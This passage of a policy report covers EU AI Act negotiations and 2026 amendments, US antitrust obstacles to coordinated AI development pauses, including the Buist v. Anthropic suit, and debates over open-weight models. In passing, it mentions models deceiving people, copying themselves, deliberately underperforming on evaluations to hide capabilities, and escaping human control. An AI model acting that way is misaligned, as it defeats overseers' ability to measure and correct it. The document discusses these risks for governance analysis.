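The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to prevent extreme risks from technology, published its first position paper on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), four months after the Commission proposed it. By the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, FLI (2022) was arguing that the law should cover general-purpose AI.

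For the last round of negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, set out what FLI wanted:

- Outside assessors should examine general-purpose systems, and developers should need a certificate from them before release.
- Developers should check who their customers are and what they do with the system, much as banks do.
- A new, independent EU body, the AI Office, should oversee developers and hear about planned releases in advance.
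- The Council should drop a clause that exempted developers who simply excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

*RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) proposed stricter rules for fewer companies. It was written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a science-policy group concerned with global catastrophic risks. The rules would cover a separate tier of "frontier models", defined at first by how much computation went into training them. Independent experts would test these models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves, and for any tendency to use those abilities. Developers would have to watch for misuse after release and be ready to restrict a model or shut it down.

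In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. By 10 November the whole Act was at risk, according to a Euractiv report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and to leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation". Under their plan, described in Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish information sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. Sanctions would come only later, if developers systematically broke their code of conduct.

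The Future of Life Institute (FLI) suspected that the governments were protecting two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Its reply, *Protect the EU AI Act*, disputed a popular comparison between general-purpose AI and a hammer, whose maker can't stop a buyer from hitting someone with it. FLI argued that a model's developer chooses the training data and can test for dangerous abilities, while a small company that builds a product on the model often can't find or repair its flaws. It also doubted that companies would stick to a voluntary code, since X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation.

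AI experts made a similar case in an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz (Euronews, 2023). But companies were lobbying too. Google (2023) argued that if the Act needed an extra tier, models should be assigned to it based on their performance in evaluations, not on computation, training data or the number of users. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details.

The negotiators kept the models in the law and created a tier for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach this total in about 29 days. Bas had suggested a threshold a tenth as high, 10^24, which only seven models exceeded at the time. The Centre for Future Generations,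 a think tank, considers the method imperfect but the best available, and notes that the EU's threshold is stricter than the 10^26 in the US executive order on AI.

Computation is easy to measure and rises fairly reliably with ability, but Bas acknowledged its weaknesses. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, and a small specialised model for drug discovery or malware could be dangerous far below the threshold. These weaknesses support Google's case for an alternative, but that alternative relies on evaluations, and a model could deliberately do badly on them to hide its capabilities. The final Act combines the two approaches by letting the Commission also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify this.

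Developers of systemic-risk models, even open-weight ones, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act no longer contains the clause FLI disliked. But it doesn't require outside certification before release or checks on customers, and the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent body. The Centre for Future Generations still sees "glaring loopholes" in the rules for the largest models and thinks the EU has far too little capacity to enforce them.

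### Who backed both agendas

Several rights groups defended the rules for foundation models when a proposal from France, Germany and Italy threatened them. In Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), Secretary General Agnès Callamard told the three governments not to give in to the technology industry and demanded an end to the use and export of facial recognition for mass surveillance. Don't Spy EU, a campaign against biometric surveillance, asked people to persuade the Italian government to drop the proposal.

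The Open Markets Institute signed a letter supporting a compromise from Spain, which then chaired the Council and wanted to keep duties for foundation models, according to its *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023).

Some of the strongest support for regulating general-purpose AI came from people who study harms that AI already causes. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla, among others, wrote a policy brief, signed by more than 50 organisations and individuals, arguing that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. The Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* criticised the same exemption for developers' disclaimers that FLI wanted to remove. Demand for duties on general-purpose models therefore came from both camps, which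 could support the same duty for different reasons, since a flaw in a widely used model might spread discrimination through thousands of products or help someone build a weapon. FLI used both arguments.

FLI gave less support in return. Brakel and Uuk shared the rights groups' objection to Article 6, saying that a company has a potential conflict of interest when it decides whether its own product is risky. But neither they nor Bas discussed bans on police AI, impact assessments or the national-security exemption. FLI is also not among the 60 organisations listed on ARTICLE 19's copy of a December letter about police AI.

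A small organisation can't campaign on every article, so this silence is not evidence of opposition. Still, Article 2's exemption for systems that only an army uses should have worried both camps, because it would cover the robot soldiers in Forethought's coup scenarios.

### Whether negotiators traded one for the other

The final talks began on Wednesday 6 December. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) reports that exceptions for police and national security were one of two issues that had by then held up the negotiations for a month. Henning writes that the negotiators seem to have agreed on foundation models after their first sitting, and that the bans and police exceptions took longer. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* fits this account, reporting that on Friday the negotiators had resolved a number of points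 but were still arguing about prohibited practices.

This order of events would allow for a trade. The Parliament wanted both binding duties for models and more bans, so once it had secured the duties, it might have given way on the bans to get a deal. Rights groups did fear a trade, but one in which negotiators gave up rights in return for having an AI Act at all. On 8 December, 70 organisations and 34 experts, by the final count in Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), sent the negotiators a letter headed "Do not trade away our rights!" The signatories, whose text also appears in ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, blamed governments and security-industry lobbyists, and didn't mention AI-safety advocates or foundation models.

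Reports of what individual negotiators did don't describe a swap either. Citing Euractiv, Henning says that Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal who negotiated for the Parliament, and Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats there, supported the Council's demands on policing at least for a time. García Pérez's party governed Spain, and Henning thinks it wanted to present a successful compromise. Brando Benifei, another of the Parliament's lead negotiators, opposed the demands, and the Parliament's team eventually agreed on a counter-offer with more bans. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quotes Benifei afterwards as saying only that the talks had been "long and intense, but the effort was worth it".

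If the Parliament had traded away the bans, the final Act should look much like the Council's text from the talks. It does on emotion recognition, where the Council got its way outside workplaces and schools. The Parliament won small concessions on live facial recognition. The Council had listed 19 kinds of crime that would justify a search for a suspect, and the final Act lists 16, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The Council wanted to give police 48 hours to ask for approval after they start scanning in an emergency, but the Act gives them 24. The Council also wanted to let police use biometrics to sort people by race, religion or political opinion if this was directly linked to a specific crime. Henning's early information was that the Parliament had blocked this, although AlgorithmWatch and its partners still found loopholes in the final ban.

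This looks like ordinary bargaining within each topic. The November dispute over models may have used up time and goodwill that the Parliament needed for the bans, and support from Amnesty and others may have helped save the rules for models, but nobody has shown either effect. There is better evidence that the two agendas faced the same opposition, since national governments resisted both and the Parliament was the main institutional supporter of both.

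### The Code of Practice

The camps' agendas compete over how companies implement the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. This list groups the camps' concerns together, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, does not.

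The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fundamental rights appear in an earlier, less specific step, among the broad kinds of harm that signatories consider when they look for further risks. A developer that follows the Code must therefore always assess loss of control, but whether it assesses large-scale discrimination depends partly on whether it considers this a systemic risk of its model.

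This ranking is defensible. Discrimination usually happens in a particular use, such as hiring or policing, and the Act's high-risk rules cover many of those uses. No rule about hiring would catch a model that evades its developer's control. But this argument works only if the high-risk rules apply and companies can't easily avoid them by classifying their own systems as not high-risk. Rights groups lost the dispute over classification in 2023, and lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026.

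The Code also has less legal weight than an official EU technical standard. According to the European Parliament's timeline, a company that follows a standard gets a presumption that it complies with the Act, but following the Code doesn't provide one. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the Code.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

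The Digital Omnibus on AI is a package of amendments that the EU presented as simplification. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

The package's largest effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Impact assessments under Article 27 are delayed too, because they apply only to high-risk systems.

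The lawmakers said the delay was needed because companies lacked the necessary technical standards and countries had been slow to set up their supervisors. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act only in October 2026. Developers of general-purpose models got no similar delay. Their duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes this as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

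The catastrophic-risk agenda's main achievement is in force, while much of the rights agenda is on hold. The difference has a more ordinary cause than the trade that rights groups feared, though the result could look like a late version of that trade. The Commission was willing to enforce the rules for models with only a voluntary code to guide companies, whereas lawmakers decided that the high-risk rules should wait for standards. Lawmakers could perhaps have used a temporary code for high-risk systems too, but they didn't, which suggests that they worried more about the burden on the many companies and agencies that use high-risk AI than about the burden on the few companies that build the largest models.

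The amendments also strengthen individual rights. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification" apps) and systems for making child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts these as two new bans, while the Commission treats them as one. The prohibition covers systems designed to make such material, as well as general systems that predictably produce it because the provider failed to take adequate precautions. Like most of the surveillance bans, it protects identifiable victims, but here the abuser is usually a private person.

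Other changes are less dramatic. More companies and agencies may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The duty to make sure staff understand AI became a duty to support their learning. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so fewer AI features inside products will count as high-risk.

Hardly anyone on either side of the argument about regulation got what they wanted. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. Rights groups had complained in 2024 that the same requirements were too weak. The delay resolves neither complaint, but it gives governments another 16 months to buy and use police and border systems before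 these requirements apply.

In early December 2026, the law stands as follows:

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans, including limits on live facial recognition by police | In force since February 2025 |
| The ban on nudification apps and AI-made child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk tier | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
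| Rules for listed high-risk uses, including searches of stored footage, and impact assessments | From 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac | Need not comply until 2030 |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |

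## Antitrust law and safety agreements between AI developers

The EU put its duties for the largest models into law, so every developer that sells them there has to comply. The US Congress has passed nothing similar, and in 2026 the heads of the leading American developers began to discuss slowing down together. That would be a form of safety coordination, in which rival developers share safety information, set limits or slow down by agreement. Such coordination conflicts with antitrust law (the American term for competition law), which disperses private power by keeping rivals from acting together.

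Developers want to coordinate because a company that takes precautions alone can fall behind its rivals. An executive order asks them to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before release. If one company offered 90 days and the others didn't, its rivals would gain two months on it. An agreement that they all offer 90 days would remove that disadvantage, but it might be illegal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses this kind of case to argue for changing the law.

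### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two main ways courts apply it. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", examining an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. For example, courts would judge an agreement between two carmakers to develop a battery together by this rule.

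Other agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning in themselves. Courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them, because they are so likely to harm competition. A joint pause in AI development looks like a restriction of output, because competitors agree to stop making and selling something.

Courts sometimes make an exception for unfamiliar arrangements, or for products that could not exist without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court noted that college teams must agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they have a game to sell. But AI developers can sell models without such agreements.

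A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, so defendants could argue that their agreement helped competition, but not that competition was too dangerous for their industry.

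*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court rejected the defence anyway. The difference is scale, and nobody knows whether a court would make an exception for that. Developers would probably do better to argue that joint testing gives customers products they can trust, since a court could count this as a benefit to competition.

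The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce antitrust law, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement to slow development had cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement even if they expect to win in court.

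In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that developers may not need a new law, because existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is more plausible for sharing test results than for a joint pause.

### Pauses ranked by legal risk

The most detailed plan for a pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's, published in 2023. Under it, evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met set safety thresholds.

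Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses alone | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Higher, but defensible |
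| Formal joint pause | All the developers sign a contract to notify one another and stop | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by law | A statute or regulation tells developers when to stop | None |

A developer pausing on its own carries the least antitrust risk of the options that need no new law, but it is also the weakest option. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

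The auditor version avoids a direct contract between rivals. If the auditor is independent and applies objective tests with no room for discretion, the developers can reasonably argue that the rule of reason applies. But one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, and a court might see the separate contracts as a single agreement.

Even a promise that one company makes alone can become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help (Felstead, 2026). The two companies would then have an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI has never defined when this promise would apply, so the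 problem is theoretical for now.

### Why an enforceable pause looks like a cartel

A joint pause works only if the developers keep to it, and better verification reduces the fine needed to deter cheating. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a company could gain a lead worth $10 billion by secretly training through a six-month pause, and that it would keep this lead even if inspectors caught it. If the chance of getting caught were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance were 90%, a fine of just over $11 billion would be enough.

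Price-fixing cartels have the same problem. Each member wants the others to keep prices high while it quietly undercuts them, so a durable cartel monitors its members and punishes cheats. A judge who saw inspections, notices and fines in an AI agreement would recognise the pattern. The documents setting out these measures would also help a plaintiff, because Felstead notes that they establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Leaving the terms vague would make the agreement harder to prove, but would also make it easier for members to break.

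Verification can also require companies to reveal their training plans to one another, which they could use to coordinate in other ways. Using an outside inspector who reported only whether each company had complied would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't change the central fact that the companies had promised one another to stop.

### The agencies' inquiry and the Senate bill

For 24 years, the FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines for companies that wanted to work with a competitor. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones, according to a comment submitted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. RAND and several other organisations urged the agencies to cover AI security in any new guidelines.

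In a June essay on AI that could design its own successors, Anthropic's research institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The new bill lists six kinds of risk, including AI that helps someone build a weapon, AI that escapes oversight, and theft or copying of a model by China and some other countries. It would let developers share information about these risks and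 agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model.

Developers that wanted to delay a model together would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase these risks overall.

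Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, argue in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely with these safeguards. They make a good case that companies need the protection. The Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies share safety information, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models.

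But the safeguards have gaps. Companies must give notice of a delay but don't need permission. The notice would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that a delay was deliberate. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay may last. Felstead's stricter proposal in March would have amended an existing law on joint research to allow restrictions on output that were time-limited, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

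The bill wouldn't protect a joint refusal to help with surveillance, either, because mass surveillance by the US government is not one of the six risks it covers. If the leading developers had all agreed to refuse what Anthropic refused the Pentagon, their joint refusal to sell could have counted as a boycott, which antitrust law also restricts. Under the bill, developers could lawfully agree to delay a model that might help build a bioweapon, but they might break the law by agreeing to keep it out of a domestic spying programme.

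Senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that risk prevention needed time to catch up and that competition for customers could make the risks worse. He also recognised the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

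The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

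President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to work together, because they could collude and stifle competition.

Some critics of the industry agreed with Amodei about the danger but not the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he observes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company has a commercial reason to want everyone to stop. It also has the most to lose by stopping alone, so its request for a joint slowdown is poor evidence of its motives either way.

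### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

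The case is unusual because it relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

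The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they don't need to, because sincere concern is not a defence. They don't object to companies slowing down separately or asking Congress for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, but believes that private agreements between profit-seeking companies make this more likely.

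The subscribers would probably have most trouble proving that there was an agreement. Several executives may endorse the same idea without promising one another anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough for a case under section 1. The subscribers' best evidence is OpenAI's confirmation that three of the companies had been working together for weeks, but the companies could have spent that time comparing safety tests. The subscribers would also have to show that their subscriptions had lost value, which means estimating how good the models would have become without the agreement.

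No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The lawsuit already supports one argument for an exemption, that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't be enough because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the agencies think. It may also discourage companies from asking for permission in public, so outsiders would know less about what they discuss.

### Doubts from the agencies and the November proposals

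Also in September, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption allowing them to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson does not oppose cooperation in general, since he had voted to keep the old guidelines. The two requests are also compatible, because a company that wants regulation may need an exemption until the regulation takes effect. But a company could equally hope to use regulation to burden small competitors and an exemption to make deals with large ones.

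In October, the Trump administration described the AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether a coordinated slowdown in AI development needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse to set standards that harm competition. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because many other social aims could then justify restraints on competition.

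On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic made this decision alone, so it belongs in the safest legal category. But pausing alone does little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

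Most of what Amodei asked for in his second essay would come from legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The principles also include a speed limit, meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider effort to pace development.

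OpenAI's proposal on the same day was legally riskier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring AI ability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

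If the companies signed such an agreement, they would be limiting the quality of their own products, which is close to the formal joint pause in Felstead's ranking. So far they have made proposals and published data. But the plaintiffs in *Buist*, who built their case from an essay and some replies, could treat these proposals and data as further evidence.

### The anti-monopoly case

Anti-monopoly groups want the government to use antitrust law against the AI industry more often, so an exemption would be the opposite of what they want. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". They would still let safety talks between companies continue, and they propose a structure for these talks until the federal government provides real leadership.

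The remedies these groups prefer would change the industry's structure. In *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, the research group AI Now Institute proposes separating businesses that can reinforce one another's power. This could mean barring companies that build foundation models from other AI markets, or "preventing chip designers from investing in AI development companies". The institute also wants closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships involving the largest cloud providers, and "bright-line" rules, which prohibit specified conduct in advance. It argues that such rules "proactively prevent harm before it can occur", while ordinary enforcement comes after the damage.

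Catastrophic-risk thinkers favour prevention for much the same reason, and both groups face the same objection. The legal scholar Barnett (2026) criticises "precrime antitrust" in generative AI, using a word from a story in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed.

Partnerships between cloud companies and developers are one of the camp's main concerns. The Open Markets Institute's roadmap, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), lists them first among the industry's competition problems, alongside exclusive deals and acquisitions. A cloud company can offer a developer the enormous computing power it needs in return for a stake, exclusive access or the developer's business as a large customer. The cloud company can gain influence over the developer without buying it, so merger law may not apply.

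Regulators and courts have done little to help the campaign. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI was not a merger it could investigate, because it didn't believe the two had stopped being distinct companies. The authority "simply threw in the towel", according to a publication from the AI Now Institute. In the United States, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over a deal that made OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim but let part of the suit continue, Law360 reported in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

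Antitrust law is strictest on agreements between rivals, such as one to hold back a dangerous model, and fairly lenient toward a cloud giant that ties itself closely to a developer. This is because agreements between rivals to restrict output nearly always hurt customers, while a deal between a supplier and its customer often helps both. But the law developed to protect buyers, and both threat models concern power that could also harm people who never bought anything.

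### Would breaking up developers help?

Breaking up the industry could mean separating the chip, cloud and model businesses, or splitting one developer into several. The two would have quite different effects.

Splitting AI chip design, cloud computing and model development among separate companies should make entrenchment harder. Google does all three, so no outside supplier can easily cut it off. After a split, the chip designer or the cloud provider could cut off the model developer. Separation wouldn't add a new developer to the race, and it might even slow the race by removing an important source of money. But it could make entrenchment easier, because if cloud giants could no longer invest in developers, only those that were already rich might be able to afford the next generation of models.

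Splitting a developer is riskier. A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety work and still finish first. If a court divided it into two companies with the same model, neither could pause for even a week without falling behind the other. Each would also have only half the chips and staff, so an intact rival might overtake both. To reduce concentration, a court would have to split all the leading developers at once, and it has no power over those in China.

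On the other hand, splitting up developers would make it harder for anyone to gain total control. More chief executives might want to seize power, but each would have fewer resources to do it with, and the others would have a strong motive to expose any attempt.

More developers would also make private safety agreements less reliable, because a single company that stayed out could be enough to ruin a pause. If each company independently had a 90% chance of joining, four companies would all join about 66% of the time, and eight would all join about 43% of the time.

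Break-ups probably reduce the risk of permanent rule by one company, but also speed up the race and somewhat raise the risk of losing control of AI. No government has ever broken up a frontier developer, so this reasoning is untested. Separating the layers seems the better option for someone who takes both dangers seriously, because it adds independent suppliers without adding competitors.

### A limit set by law

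Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, although he thinks it unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined capability threshold, the companies would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The main options compare as follows:

| Option | Protects developers from private lawsuits? | Binds developers that don't want to slow down? | Who decides on a pause? |
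|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | No | No | Developers |
| The Senate bill | Yes, if they prove their purpose | No | Developers, after notifying the Justice Department |
| A legal limit | Yes, while they comply with it | Yes, within the country's reach | Congress or a regulator |

A legal limit could meet the main demand of each side. It would apply to every developer in the country, and no court would treat its inspections and fines as a cartel's. It would also take the decision away from the companies, as Karpf and AI Now want. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed any exemption, argued for regulation in advance, saying the major developers had shown they couldn't be trusted to protect the public. The *Buist* plaintiffs wouldn't object to such a law either.

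How much a limit on AI development disperses power depends on its design. A freeze stops every company where it is, so one that is a year ahead stays a year ahead. Anti-monopoly groups therefore have good reason to oppose a long freeze, even one that Congress imposes. A cap on capability stops only the companies that have reached it. If the leader reached the cap in January and its nearest rival in December, they would be level by the end of the year. Because a cap limits the leader's advantage and lets competitors catch up, it should appeal to both camps.

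A cap still needs an accurate measure of capability. If Kaplan is right that perplexity is easy to manipulate, a company could stay nominally under the cap while its model became much more powerful. If the requirements cost so much to meet that only the largest companies could approach the cap, they could also shield those companies from competition.

Even with a perfect measure, an American law wouldn't stop developers abroad, which is why Anthropic wants any pause to include several countries. A limit that exempted the military, as the EU's AI Act does, would also hold companies to the cap while letting the government exceed it. Digital-rights groups and people who worry about coups would then have helped to create a state with better AI than anyone else.

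## Whether to spread or restrict access to advanced AI

Giving everyone access to the best models is one way to stop the state from having better AI than the public. Wide access checks a would-be ruler, because rivals, auditors and journalists can use AI that is nearly as good, but it also arms terrorists and criminals. Restricting access keeps advanced AI from more of these attackers, but gives more power to the few people who still have it.

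Digital-rights groups mostly favour wide access. Catastrophic-risk thinkers disagree among themselves, depending on which catastrophe they expect. Someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics or an AI takeover will want only a few closely guarded developers to have the best AI, while someone who mainly fears a coup will want many institutions to have it, though many people fear all three.

### The case for open models and private use

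An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. People who run it on their own computers need no account, so no company can read their questions, hand them to the police or cut off access.

Digital-rights groups defend encryption on similar grounds. It hides criminals' messages as well as dissidents', but a weakness built in for the police makes everyone less secure. In Dan Bernstein's case, EFF also fought the idea that a person needs the government's permission to publish software. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because encryption mostly protects its user, while a capable model can also help its user attack someone else.

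Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for how much an open model adds to that danger. In comments to a US agency, CDT (2024) compared open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as the internet. It concluded that the benefits of openness were probably substantial and that the added risks needed more rigorous research. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but models have since become much better at hacking. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month of 2026, which no search engine could have done.

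The two camps clashed over licensing-style rules in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of the largest models vouch for the models' safety. In a letter to the state senate, EFF (2024) objected that the bill didn't define terms such as "unsafe behavior" and exposed developers to criminal penalties if their predictions were wrong. The bill also required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers, keep records for seven years and be able to shut a model down. EFF warned that the bill didn't make clear when officials could demand the records or a shutdown, which could let the government control models people were using lawfully.

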